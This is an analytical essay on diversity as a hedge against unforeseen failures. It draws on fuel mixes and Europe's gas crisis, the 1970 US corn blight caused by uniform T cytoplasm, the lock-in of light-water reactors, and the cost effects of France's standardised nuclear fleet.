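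If the costs of two sources each have a standard deviation of 20% and are uncorrelated, an even mix has a standard deviation of about 14%. If their correlation is 0.8, as it might be for two fossil fuels, the mix has a standard deviation of about 19%, so adding the second source barely reduces the risk. Wind has no fuel cost, so it can reduce the risk of a fossil-fuelled system even if it costs more on its own. Awerbuch argued on these grounds that existing mixes would benefit from more wind, geothermal and other renewables.

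This approach avoids choosing disparities by hand and gives a planner a premium expressed in money. But the result depends on whose risk the analyst measures. Electricity prices often rise with gas prices, so the owner of a gas plant can recover much of a fuel price rise from customers. A mix that is safe for the owner may therefore be risky for customers.

The method also assumes that prices will move together in future as they did in the past. Adams and Jamasb (2016), in *Optimal Power Generation Portfolios with Renewables*, built a British portfolio of four technologies from prices between 2009 and 2013. Those years included no price shock like that of August 2022, when LNG prices reached €336 per megawatt-hour, according to European Energy Innovation's *The Shifting Currents of European Gas* (2024). Mean–variance theory suits risk, where past data are a fair guide, but it assigns no value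 to protection against an event that has never affected prices.

### The argument against fuel diversity

Some critics think governments should not aim for fuel diversity at all. *Why Risk and Reliability Matter More Than Fuel Diversity* (Hartman, 2017), written for the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that diversity is a poor substitute for what people want, which is manageable risk and a reliable supply. A portfolio split evenly between shares and bonds is more diverse than one with 90% bonds, but it is also riskier. Similarly, the fuel mix of PJM, the largest American grid operator, became more diverse between 2010 and 2016 as it shifted from coal towards gas and wind, but such a shift can also make prices more volatile.

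Counting fuels can also miss the weak point in a system. Hartman notes that a grid that gets 25% of its power from gas through one congested pipeline may be less secure than one that gets 50% through a good network with spare capacity. D can similarly fail to detect a part that several power plant designs share.

Hartman's best evidence on the diversity premium comes from the late 2000s, when American utilities persuaded regulators to approve advanced coal and nuclear plants, partly as a hedge against volatile gas prices. Construction cost overruns then far exceeded what the gas price risk seemed to be worth. The appeal to diversity may also have been a cover for other aims. Resources' *How Reliable Is DOE's Grid Reliability Study* observes that for the Trump administration "fuel diversity" meant more coal, and that the government's own study did not equate fuel diversity with reliability.

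Hartman would have grid operators pay directly for specific services, such as the ability to raise output quickly, and leave investors to manage their own risks. This is probably the better policy for hazards people can identify. It offers less protection against ignorance, because nobody can write a contract to cover an unknown failure. The comparison with shares and bonds is limited in the same way, because it only holds if the planner knows which technology is the safe one.

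### Europe's loss of Russian gas

Before 2022, measures of fuel diversity were reassuring for Europe. Chalvatzis and Ioannidis found that the diversity of the EU's primary energy had improved by 14.2% on the Shannon index, while the EU's dependence on imports rose to 58%. An index of fuels does not distinguish between gas from a hostile supplier and gas from a friendly one.

Russia's share of Europe's gas supply fell from 24% in 2021 to 9% in 2024, according to Mahmood's British government article *Diversity of supply of natural gas in Europe, 2024* (2025). Brookings' *Europe's messy Russian gas divorce* recounts that many Europeans had thought the trade was safe because Russia had no infrastructure to sell that gas elsewhere. They knew that a supplier could cut them off but misjudged how likely this was, so they faced uncertainty rather than ignorance.

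Europe replaced much of the gas with LNG, which ships can bring from many countries. Wyatt (2023), in *Diversity and security of gas supply in Europe, 2022*, reports that LNG rose from 13% of Europe's gas supply in 2021 to 22% in 2022, and that imports from the United States tripled. Britain's large import terminals took in extra LNG and passed gas on to the continent. Slee-Lamb (2024), in *Diversity of supply of natural gas in Europe, 2023*, reports that European gas demand fell a further 8% in 2023, partly because of high prices, warm weather and policies to reduce consumption. Sadamori, in *The imperative of energy security*, judges that the price rises were very damaging but that Russia's attempt to use gas for political leverage failed.

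Having other suppliers therefore limited the physical shortage, but only because there were terminals to receive their gas. It did much less to limit the price, since buyers who had never used Russian gas were now competing for the same cargoes. Power stations that use other fuels protect better against a high gas price, provided that they are working. French nuclear output fell during the gas crisis, which helped make Britain a net exporter of electricity in 2022 for the first time in over 40 years, according to *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (2026), from Britain's energy ministry, DESNZ.

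### How governments measure diversity now

Official measures now cover suppliers closely. The International Energy Agency (IEA) rates the diversity of oil and gas imports by the same calculation as the Simpson index, applied to suppliers' shares (Gervais, 2025, *Energy security data and indicators at the IEA*). Sadamori's list of the IEA's electricity indicators includes import dependence, spare capacity and the frequency of power cuts, but no index of the fuel mix.

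Nearly 70% of the IEA's current members had a highly concentrated mix of fuels in their total energy supply in 1973, and none do today, according to the IEA's *Are governments better positioned to respond to energy security risks today* (2025). The IEA also reports growing use of storage, which works whatever the cause of a shortage. Rules requiring gas stocks covered 10% of the world's net gas imports in 2015 and 32% in 2025.

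In 2008 Britain's official energy indicators included a Shannon index, which measures diversity. The security chapter of the energy ministry's 2026 booklet instead compares maximum supply with peak demand. The margin in 2025/26 was 78% for gas and around 20% for electricity. This helps to assess whether supply can meet demand in a cold winter, but a system with only one type of power plant could have a large margin and still fail if a shared fault closed every plant.

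Mahmood applies the Shannon index to gas suppliers and weights each one by its political stability. Britain's score fell from 0.46 in 2023 to 0.40 in 2024 because its largest suppliers gained share, although the number of suppliers stayed the same. The weighting measures the chance that a supplier's government will be destabilised or overthrown, so it leaves out the risk that a stable government will decide to stop selling gas.

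None of these measures includes disparity, and European policy now defines diversification even more narrowly. An EU regulation adopted in January 2026 requires national plans to diversify gas supplies, but it counts only the removal of Russian gas. Piria, Szulecki and Lentschig (2026) point out in *Europe's diversification paradox* that a country could therefore claim to be fully diversified while buying all its gas from one other supplier. In the first half of 2026 the United States supplied 40% of the gas that the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) imported from outside, and Russia supplied 20%, up from a combined 55% a year earlier. Piria and colleagues treat Norwegian gas as domestic, which makes imports look more concentrated than if Norway counted as a supplier. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also suspended most of their LNG deliveries in 2026 because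 of the war with Iran, which left Europe with fewer alternatives if American gas became unavailable.

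## The American corn blight of 1970

In 1970 a new strain of a fungus destroyed about 15% of the corn crop in the United States. Farmers had planted many different hybrids, but most shared an inherited trait that made them vulnerable to it. The epidemic became a standard example of the danger of monoculture, a farming term that writers on software and AI later borrowed.

### Why seed companies adopted the trait

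Hybrid corn is a cross between inbred lines, and it yields more than the corn grown before the 1920s. To produce the seed, a company plants two lines in the same field and lets one pollinate the other. But each corn plant also makes its own pollen, in the tassel at the top, and self-fertilised seed grows into a weaker crop. Workers therefore have to pull the tassels off the female rows, which bear the seed, before the pollen sheds.

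In *Detasseling Doom* (1957), Fessenden put the detasselling workforce at 125,000 people on the busiest day of the season, with more than 20,000 at one company. They had to work in any weather, and a labour shortage or a wet week could spoil the seed. The Harvard Crimson's *New Hybrid Slashes Cost of Seed* called detasselling the most expensive part of the business, but Fessenden thought companies cared more about convenience than cost.

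Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or T cytoplasm, made the work unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. Breeders found a type in Texas that stops the tassel from making working pollen. By crossing plants that carried it with an existing inbred line for five to seven generations, they could produce a sterile version of that line. According to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, other sterile cytoplasms existed, but companies preferred the Texas one because it stayed sterile in hot weather.

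A farmer's crop still needs pollen to form grain. Breeders solved this with restorer genes, which the male parent passes on to make the hybrid fertile again. Until they had bred these genes into enough lines, companies blended seed from sterile plants with normal seed, usually about two to one. The blend was an unintended hedge, and the need for it disappeared as restorer genes spread. By 1970 T cytoplasm was in 85% to 90% of American corn, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

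### How the epidemic spread

Southern corn leaf blight was a familiar disease that had seldom done much damage in the United States. But the new strain, race T, produces a toxin that harms plants with T cytoplasm by disabling their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. It rotted the stalks and ears as well as the leaves, and could kill a very susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days.

Race T appeared in Florida in February 1970 and spread north on the wind, reaching Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Farmers in the Corn Belt, the Midwestern states that grow most of the country's corn, had already planted by the time it was heading there.

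Bauer estimates that blight and drought together cut the harvest by about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15%, from a forecast of 4.8 billion. Later reviews give similar figures for the blight. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15% of the crop and $1 billion. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, put it at 16%, or about $8 billion in today's money. Shike's figure of 25% seems too high. Doyle (2001), in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, a reprint of a 1985 chapter, reports that some southern states lost more than half their corn.

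### Many hybrids with the same cytoplasm

Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, noted in the spring of 1970 that American hybrids came from many inbred lines but had "essentially uniform" cytoplasm. The hybrids therefore had high variety but low disparity in the one respect that mattered, their cytoplasm.

The crop's parentage was also fairly uniform. Six inbred lines were parents of the hybrids on 71% of the hybrid corn area in 1970, according to a National Academy of Sciences report cited in Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*. But using more lines would not have stopped race T if companies had put them all into T cytoplasm. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) makes the general point that even genetically dissimilar crops are vulnerable if they share one susceptible trait.

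A field in Indiana showed how much the cytoplasm mattered. The seed company Pioneer had a new hybrid that it had not yet converted to T cytoplasm, and one of its scientists gave his father enough seed for 15 acres. The field looked so healthy that farmers drove from all over to find out what the father had done differently.

Stirling's measure D would probably not have revealed the danger. An analyst in 1965 would have based the disparities on yield, pedigree or resistance to known diseases, and would hardly have considered cytoplasm, because resistance to almost every known crop disease depended on genes in the nucleus. A plain list of what the hybrids had in common would have included cytoplasm, but would not by itself have shown that it was dangerous.

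### Ignorance or neglect

The first warnings came from the Philippines, where plant breeders reported in 1962 and 1965 that the same species of fungus was badly damaging hybrids with T cytoplasm, and that they had seen this as early as 1957. Villareal (1963) studied the link in a master's thesis, *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot*.

Hooker and his colleagues looked into it in 1963 by testing the same inbred lines in Illinois, with T and with normal cytoplasm. They found no difference and did not publish the result. Donald Duvick of Pioneer suggested in 1965 that the Philippine environment had made weakened plants more susceptible. But Hooker's tests had not used race T, so they could show only that T cytoplasm was safe against the strains he tried. A test with fungus from the Philippines might have given a different result, although importing it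 would have been risky.

A stronger warning came from Wisconsin, where a different fungus began to cause yellow leaf blight in 1967. Gayle Worf and Deane Arny planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only the plants with T cytoplasm were susceptible. In autumn 1968 Worf urged seed producers to go back to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed replied, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?", as Worf recalls in the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

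At least one company, Funk Brothers, returned to an older kind of hybrid after noticing as early as 1968 that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to milder strains of blight. Hooker's group isolated race T from an Illinois field in September 1969, but by then the seed for 1970 was already in storage.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky argue that the epidemic was unusually bad luck rather than a grievous error by breeders and seed companies. This seems fair for the years before 1968 but less convincing afterwards, because the Wisconsin experiment had shown that T cytoplasm could make corn susceptible to disease. The European Environment Agency would call this institutional ignorance, because the information existed but went largely unused. However, the companies grew the seed for 1970 in the summer of 1969, so Worf's warning left them only one season to change.

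Iowa farmers sued about sixty seed companies, alleging that the companies had known of the weakness before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. The state's Supreme Court dismissed the case as an improper class action, without deciding whether the allegation was true. The National Academy of Sciences' 1972 report excused the Philippine researchers for not predicting an epidemic, but Hooker co-wrote it, so it was not a fully independent judgement on how Americans had handled the warnings.

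### The return to normal cytoplasm

Normal cytoplasm already provided resistance, so companies did not have to breed a new kind. They also still had normal versions of their inbred lines, because a sterile line makes no pollen and could be maintained only by repeatedly crossing it with its normal counterpart. Companies could therefore return to the old method by hiring people to pull tassels.

Even so, they could not produce enough seed in one winter, although some grew an extra crop in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. In December 1970 the seed trade expected the next year's seed to be 22% normal cytoplasm, 40% T cytoplasm and 38% a blend of the two, according to Lancaster Farming's *Good Pa. Corn Crop Forecast in 1971* (1970). Companies sent much of the resistant seed to the South to slow the blight's spread, and sold susceptible seed in cooler, drier states. Some farmers paid two or three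 times the market price for resistant seed, and thieves hijacked a truckload of it.

The 1971 harvest set a national record for yield. Bauer attributes this mostly to cool, dry weather, which held the fungus back in the Corn Belt. In Kentucky, the type of seed mattered more. Poneleit and Evans (1971) report in *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test* that most of the state's crop had normal cytoplasm and did well, while the fungus severely damaged plants with T cytoplasm. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for the whole country.

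The recovery therefore took two years, and the country was lucky with the weather in the first year. It also had large stocks of grain, which Doyle thinks could have covered two very bad harvests. A country whose people got half their calories from corn, such as Guatemala or Kenya, would have been in much greater danger.

Detasselling still employed tens of thousands of Midwestern teenagers two decades after its return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summer jobs still sprout in a fertile field* (1991). The average price of hybrid seed rose from $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to $25 in 1974, which Doyle attributes to the difficulty of producing resistant seed.

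### What a mixed crop would have cost

Sumner and Littrell's *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology* reports a 1971 field trial in Georgia in which blends of the two cytoplasms lost yield in direct proportion to the percentage of plants with T cytoplasm. This result allows an estimate of what a mixed crop would have saved. If 87.5% of the national crop had T cytoplasm and the national loss was 15%, the average loss on susceptible land was about 17%. With T cytoplasm on only half the land, the national loss would have been about 8.6%.

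The cost of the labour is harder to estimate. If all 125,000 of Fessenden's workers worked 15 eight-hour days at $2 an hour, detasselling the whole crop would cost $30 million a year. This estimate overstates the number of workers on most days, but leaves out transport, supervision and damage to the plants. The table applies these assumptions to different mixes and values the actual loss at $1 billion.

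| Share of crop with T cytoplasm | Loss in 1970 | Value of loss | Extra labour cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% (actual) | 15% | $1,000 million | $0 |
| 67% (as in the 1950s blends) | 11.4% | $760 million | $6 million |
| 50% | 8.6% | $570 million | $11 million |
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $26 million |

The half-and-half crop would have saved about $430 million in 1970 for a diversity premium of $11 million a year, so it would pay for itself if such an epidemic came at least once every 38 years or so. A much more pessimistic estimate assumes that detasselling caused the whole rise in seed prices by 1974, which comes to $90 million a year on 8 million bushels of seed, Fessenden's figure for the annual requirement. The half-and-half crop would then cost about $39 million a year and pay for itself if an epidemic came every 11 years. Companies had used T cytoplasm widely for about a decade when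 race T struck. One epidemic is too few to estimate how often they occur, but the hedge looks cheap on the first estimate and at least defensible on the second.

The estimated savings may be too low, because a fungus with fewer susceptible plants to live on produces fewer spores. But the 15% loss includes some drought damage, which a mixed crop would not have prevented.

On these figures, a crop with no T cytoplasm would have done even better. The case for a mix is that nobody in 1965 knew which cytoplasm would fail. But a breeder who wanted more diversity then would probably have added inbred lines, which would have cost money and done nothing against race T. Using several kinds of sterile cytoplasm could have kept much of the saving in labour, though some plants would have produced pollen in hot weather.

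### Diversity in the field and in reserve

After the epidemic the National Academy of Sciences recommended more diversity in farmers' fields and in breeding stocks, and more government effort to collect and store seed. Duvick later surveyed American breeding programmes and found that the share of corn land relying on the six leading inbred lines had fallen to 43% by 1980. He argued that more diversity was available than the fields showed. Breeders had 454 corn hybrids on the market and 7,642 in advanced trials, and a successful hybrid lasted only about seven years before another replaced it.

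Duvick worked for the largest hybrid corn seed company, but the recovery from the blight supports his argument about reserves. Stored or little-used varieties mainly provide flexibility, and they help only if someone can multiply the seed in time. The National Research Council was more worried. It called seed collections an insurance policy, but warned that companies kept their sales figures private and many government agencies had stopped collecting data on which varieties farmers planted. Without such data, it is hard to know how much of a crop shares a weakness.

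Recent accounts put more weight on detection and research. Balint-Kurti and Pataky credit the end of the epidemic to careful public research. In an account the University of Wisconsin published in October 2025, Worf warns that the vulnerability of genetic monoculture "will never go away" and calls for continued training in traditional plant pathology.

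## How one type of nuclear reactor displaced the others

Seed companies could abandon T cytoplasm within two years because they still had normal versions of their inbred lines. Returning to a discarded technology is harder when nobody has maintained it. In the 1950s engineers were developing several promising kinds of nuclear reactor, but most of the world's nuclear power stations now use one of them, the light-water reactor.

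Reactors differ mainly in their coolant, which carries heat out of the core, and their moderator, which slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both and needs enriched uranium. Heavy-water reactors, such as Canada's Candu, use water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and can run on natural uranium. Early British and French power reactors used graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

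### The Navy's head start

The economist Robin Cowan attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy (*Nuclear Power Reactors*, 1990). Diesel engines need air, so the Navy wanted a submarine engine that could run underwater. Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's reactor programme, chose light water before his other studies were finished. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Its main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had built or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

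The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, also came from this programme. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* reports that Rickover's team adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier and had the station running in less than four years. The US Atomic Energy Commission had wanted more research first, but others in government overruled it.

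General Electric and Westinghouse then offered turnkey contracts, which fixed the price before construction began and made the manufacturer pay for any overrun. In 1963 General Electric promised that its Oyster Creek station would produce electricity for 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Commission had estimated a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. The US government also subsidised reactors in Europe, but only types that had been tested in the United States.

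Utilities soon ordered reactors far larger than those with an operating record. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was 926 megawatts. Cowan suggests that American and European buyers, who had little operating evidence to share, also took reassurance from one another. When Europeans gave up their own gas-graphite design, American utilities had more reason to trust light water, and the rush of American orders in turn encouraged the Europeans.

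### Arthur's model of lock-in

Cowan's theory comes from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), in which the economist Brian Arthur modelled a market where people arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Each person is equally likely to be type R, who prefers A, or type S, who prefers B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose an R user values A at 10 plus the number of people who have already adopted it, and B at 8 plus the number who have adopted B. An S user values B at 10 plus its adopters and A at 8 plus its adopters. At first R users choose A and S users choose B. But once B leads by more than two adopters, its popularity outweighs the R users' preference for A, and they choose B as well. From then on everybody chooses B, so its lead keeps growing. If A gets more than two ahead instead, everybody chooses A.

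Which technology wins depends on the order in which people arrive. The process is like tossing a coin until either heads or tails is three ahead, which takes nine tosses on average. With no head start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning. If B starts with one adopter, its chance rises to 67%, and with two, to 83%. The Navy gave light water this kind of head start.

After lock-in, a modest subsidy has no effect. If B leads by ten adopters, an R user gains 8 more from B than from A, and an S user gains 12 more, so a subsidy of 5 for A changes nobody's choice. A subsidy above 12 would lead both types to choose A, and if it lasted long enough, it would drive B out of the market. Arthur therefore warned that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has little margin for error.

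The model leaves out a good deal, including users who wait to see which technology improves and owners who set prices. Arthur also recognised that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption run out, which may matter for reactors. Cowan cites an estimate by Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by only another 4%. If learning faded that quickly, buyers' expectations probably did more than construction experience to shut out the rivals.

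### Whether a better reactor lost

The historical record supports Cowan's account of how light water reactors got ahead. Cowan also presents them as the inferior technology, which is much harder to establish.

Some evidence favours the rivals. In operating records up to 1987, heavy-water reactors performed better on average than light-water ones. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors also looked more reliable than other types from the mid-1980s, long after most buyers had chosen. But the averages don't allow for differences in national regulation, and light-water reactors look much better when each country counts equally. Reliability is also only one factor in cost, and some of the favourable figures for Candu came from the utility that ran the reactors.

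Buyers in the 1950s had even less evidence. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarised American cost studies that ranked a light-water design cheapest, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, was second at 0.65 cents, and another light-water design was third at 0.68 cents. The most expensive design, with a graphite moderator and sodium coolant, was put at 1.03 cents, but Stern thought even that gap might be within the margin of uncertainty.

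Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. Nobody can observe that benefit for gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors, because engineers never built and improved hundreds of them. Liebowitz and Margolis, two critics of the lock-in literature, object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that claims about which technology would have been superior can be neither proved nor refuted.

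Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices have lasting effects, but they count lock-in as a mistake only if somebody knew, or could have known, of a better, feasible choice. If people did the best they could with what they knew, the outcome may be regrettable but not inefficient. They also think avoidable mistakes are rare, because anyone who knows of a better technology can profit by promoting it. Its owner could subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones.

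Their main example is home video. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but VHS, which could record for longer, was outselling it within months of launching there in 1977. This is good evidence that a better product can overcome a lead when buyers can easily see the difference, but reactor buyers have to wait years for comparable evidence of which design is better.

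The turnkey contracts also fit their account of how owners promote a technology, but offer less reassurance that the best one wins. General Electric and Westinghouse had reason to promote the design they sold whether or not it was the best, and the Navy had already paid for much of its development. Foresight doesn't necessarily help either, since Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about what later users will choose can make lock-in worse.

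Under ignorance, almost any choice of design would pass the test that Liebowitz and Margolis propose, because a flaw that nobody has conceived of cannot count against a design. But some decisions about how fast to commit would fail it. In 1968 utilities knew that nobody had run a light-water reactor of 926 megawatts for a year, even though they could not have known which type of reactor would prove best. Ordering fewer until one had run for that long was a feasible alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis would reasonably ask whether the benefit of waiting exceeded the cost, and under ignorance nobody can calculate that. Their standard therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait, though it could as easily fall on those who want to commit.

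### Collingridge's tests for a correctable technology

Collingridge also described what makes a technology easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that the cost of control is what it takes to apply a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. A technology is insensitive to error if people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and if the mistake leaves them little worse off than the right decision would have. He also wanted planners to keep other options available. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were a long lead time, large units, high capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure.

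The table applies these tests to a large reactor and an onshore wind farm.

| Test | Large reactor | Onshore wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Often ten years or more | Usually a few years |
| Unit size | About 1,000 megawatts or more | A few megawatts per turbine |
| Capital intensity | High | High |
| Special infrastructure | Fuel plants, waste stores and a specialist regulator | Grid connections and backup for calm weather |
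| Cost of control | High, since a repair can close the whole plant | Lower, since crews can repair turbines one at a time |
| Insensitivity to error | Low, since a fault may appear only after years of spending | Higher, if the fault appears in the first few turbines |
| Options kept open | Few, since one order commits a large budget | More, since the owner can change supplier between orders |

The wind farm does better on most tests, mainly because its units are small. A developer who finds a fault in the first ten of a hundred turbines can choose a different model for the other ninety. This advantage disappears if the fault emerges only after all hundred are running.

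Wind power is at least as capital-intensive as nuclear power, because it needs no fuel and almost all the money is spent before it generates any electricity. Collingridge advised choosing low fixed costs when the cost of control is unknown. A gas-fired plant meets that test better than either, because its owner can stop buying fuel if the plant turns out to be a mistake. But gas plants can depend on an unreliable supplier, as Europe found in 2022.

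### The hedging circle

Planners can also get locked in by trying to be careful, a pattern Collingridge called the hedging circle. Electricity planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast growth in demand on the high side and build more of the large plants they already know. Consumers then use more electricity because supply is plentiful. Demand rises roughly as forecast, which seems to justify both the forecast and the next round of plants.

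Within the circle, adding another large plant looks like the safe choice because planners consider only the harm of failing to meet the forecast demand. Small plants and energy efficiency look risky by comparison, although they would make it easier to change course if demand grew slowly. The circle can break if consumers don't use the extra supply, since idle plants are hard to ignore, but by then the money has already been spent.

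The planners are partly right, because spare capacity protects against a cold winter or a broken power line. Their mistake is to guard against one known hazard in a way that leaves them more exposed to unknown ones.

Genus and Stirling conclude from Collingridge's work that governments should avoid using subsidies to pick winners and should try to preserve alternatives. American subsidies for reactors in Europe did the opposite by favouring the types that already had a record in the United States.

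### When splitting the investment pays

Keeping several technologies going may also help even when there are no surprises, because engineers can combine them. *Optimal diversity* (van den Bergh, 2008) models the choice between concentrating investment to gain increasing returns and spreading it in the hope of a useful combination. Depending on the conditions, the best choice can be an even split, an uneven split or putting everything into one option.

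Zeppini and van den Bergh (2013), in *Optimal Diversity in Investments with Recombinant Innovation*, solved a version of the model exactly. An investor puts a share α of a budget into one technology and the rest into another, with further money for a combination of the two, such as a hybrid car. In the simplest case, the value compared with backing only one technology is

V = α^s + (1 − α)^s + C^s α^s (1 − α)^s

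Here s measures returns to scale. Doubling the investment doubles its value if s is 1 and multiplies it by 2.3 if s is 1.2. C is higher when a combination is more likely and when the investor puts more money into it. An even split maximises the chance of a combination but loses some of the gains from scale.

| Returns to scale (s) | Even split, no combination possible (C = 0) | Even split, C = 1 |
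|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| 1.27 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Backing one technology always scores 1, so with C at 1, an even split is better as long as s is below about 1.27. In a version where a combination becomes more likely as the original technologies grow, diversity does better only over a long enough period, and stronger returns to scale make that period longer, so an investor who needs quick results would specialise.

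This comparison favours diversity too much. With C at 1, the investor who splits the budget spends at least an extra quarter of it on the combination, while the specialist is given no extra money. If the specialist could put the same extra quarter into the single technology, its value at s = 1.2 would be 1.31, well above the even split's 1.06. The even split would then win only if the combination were worth about twice what it cost. Some combinations surely are, but the investor has to expect that in advance.

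In 1967 Britain opened a 92-megawatt heavy-water prototype reactor. Cowan quotes a 1971 description of the design as the best of American, Canadian and British technology, but Britain never built a full-size version.

### The alternatives in 2025 and 2026

Some rivals of the light-water reactor survived. Canada still runs its Candu reactors, and India opened another heavy-water reactor of its own design in 2025. Britain stopped building advanced gas-cooled reactors decades ago but still runs the remaining ones. Their survival fits Arthur's point that technologies can share a market when the gains from adoption level off, but it also owes much to governments that wanted a national design.

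Other designs survived mainly as research. Cowan cites a May 1984 article in *Science*, "The Gas Reactor Makes a Comeback", but the last commercial gas-cooled station in the United States closed five years later. China put a new kind of gas-cooled reactor into commercial operation in 2023. In the United States, Kairos Power is building a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, and in December 2025 the nuclear regulator finished its safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to run in Wyoming.

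TerraPower's project gives some idea of the cost of restarting. The US government agreed to pay up to $2 billion, about half the expected cost at the time, for a 345-megawatt plant. The total overstates the cost of reviving the design, because it includes the ordinary cost of building a power station. Fuel was also an obstacle, because the reactor needs more highly enriched fuel than light-water reactors use, and the only commercial supplier was Russian. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower delayed the opening by at least two years.

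These projects show that engineers can revive an abandoned type of reactor, but that doing so takes a decade or more, which is too slow to replace a fleet that has to close suddenly. Light-water reactors also continue to attract new buyers. Ontario, the home of Candu, chose a light-water design for a new series of small reactors and began building the first in 2025.

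## France's standardised reactors: cheaper to build, faulty together

A country that has settled on light-water reactors still has to decide how many versions to build. American utilities ordered many versions, while in France a single utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered and ran 58 reactors in a few standard series. This probably saved a great deal of money. But in late 2021 EDF found cracks in one of its newest reactors and had to check the others, and in 2022 French nuclear output fell to its lowest level since 1988.

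### The fleet

All the French reactors use water under high pressure, which stops it from boiling in the core. They come in three sizes and five series, and reactors in the same series have essentially the same design. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) describes what EDF changed between series. The 900-megawatt series differ in part of their cooling systems. The P'4 series differs from the P4 series in the layout of the structure around the fuel and its circuits. The N4 series has new steam generators, pumps and control rooms.

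The table combines the regulator's count of reactors with average costs worked out from Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's data. The costs exclude interest, and the CP0 average includes two reactors at Fessenheim that have since closed.

| Series | Reactors in 2022 | Megawatts each | Construction cost per kilowatt (2010 euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 4 | 900 | €870 |
| CPY | 28 | 900 | €1,090 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | €1,280 |
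| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | €1,220 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | €1,440 |

### Evidence that standard designs cost less

The most direct evidence comes from *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013), which compares French and American reactors using 128 observations. A slow project costs more, but a utility can also pay extra to finish sooner. To separate these two effects, the paper uses expected growth in electricity demand, which gives a utility a reason to hurry but should not otherwise change what a reactor costs.

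They measured standardisation with the Simpson index of the models under construction, which is 1 when every reactor is the same model. A rise of 0.1 in the index shortened construction by about 5%, and each 1% cut in construction time lowered cost by about 1.9%. They argue that standardisation saves time because suppliers and the safety regulator can work faster with fewer designs.

Builders also learned from experience, but only when the same architect-engineer (the firm that manages construction) built the same model again. Experience with other models was associated with longer construction times. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel put the saving on the second reactor at 12.4%. This seems too high, because the second reactor doubles a firm's experience and they used a formula meant for small percentage changes. Their estimate implies a saving of about 8%.

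A 10% larger stock of nuclear patents, a measure of innovation, was associated with costs about 14% higher. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel attribute this to safety improvements that made reactors more complex. A utility that keeps building the same design may therefore save money partly by forgoing such improvements.

They then looked at construction times in six countries and again found that uniformity helped, after allowing for reactor size, demand and national differences. But other factors clearly matter too, since Britain had the most uniform programme, with an average index of 0.86, and took 8.6 years per reactor, while Japan averaged 0.34 and took 4.1 years.

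### Did French costs rise anyway?

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, estimated that the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 3.5 between the reactors of 1974 and those EDF finished after 1990, and called this "negative learning by doing". Such a rise under a single builder with standard designs would seem to show that standardisation does little to control costs, but Grubler partly blamed EDF's fading commitment to standardisation.

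Grubler had to infer construction costs from EDF's yearly investment totals. In 2012 the French audit office published the actual costs, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found a rise of only about 1.5 times from the first pair of reactors to the last. This comparison slightly understates the rise, because the second-to-last pair, at Chooz, cost almost twice as much per kilowatt as the first. Even so, Grubler's figure was much too high.

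Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell slightly as EDF repeated a type, by roughly 0.6% for each reactor of that type completed. They had data on only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, construction time and total experience all rose together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. They concluded that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, while the French–American study found that they cost less. Both studies found that repeating a design lowers costs, but their exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

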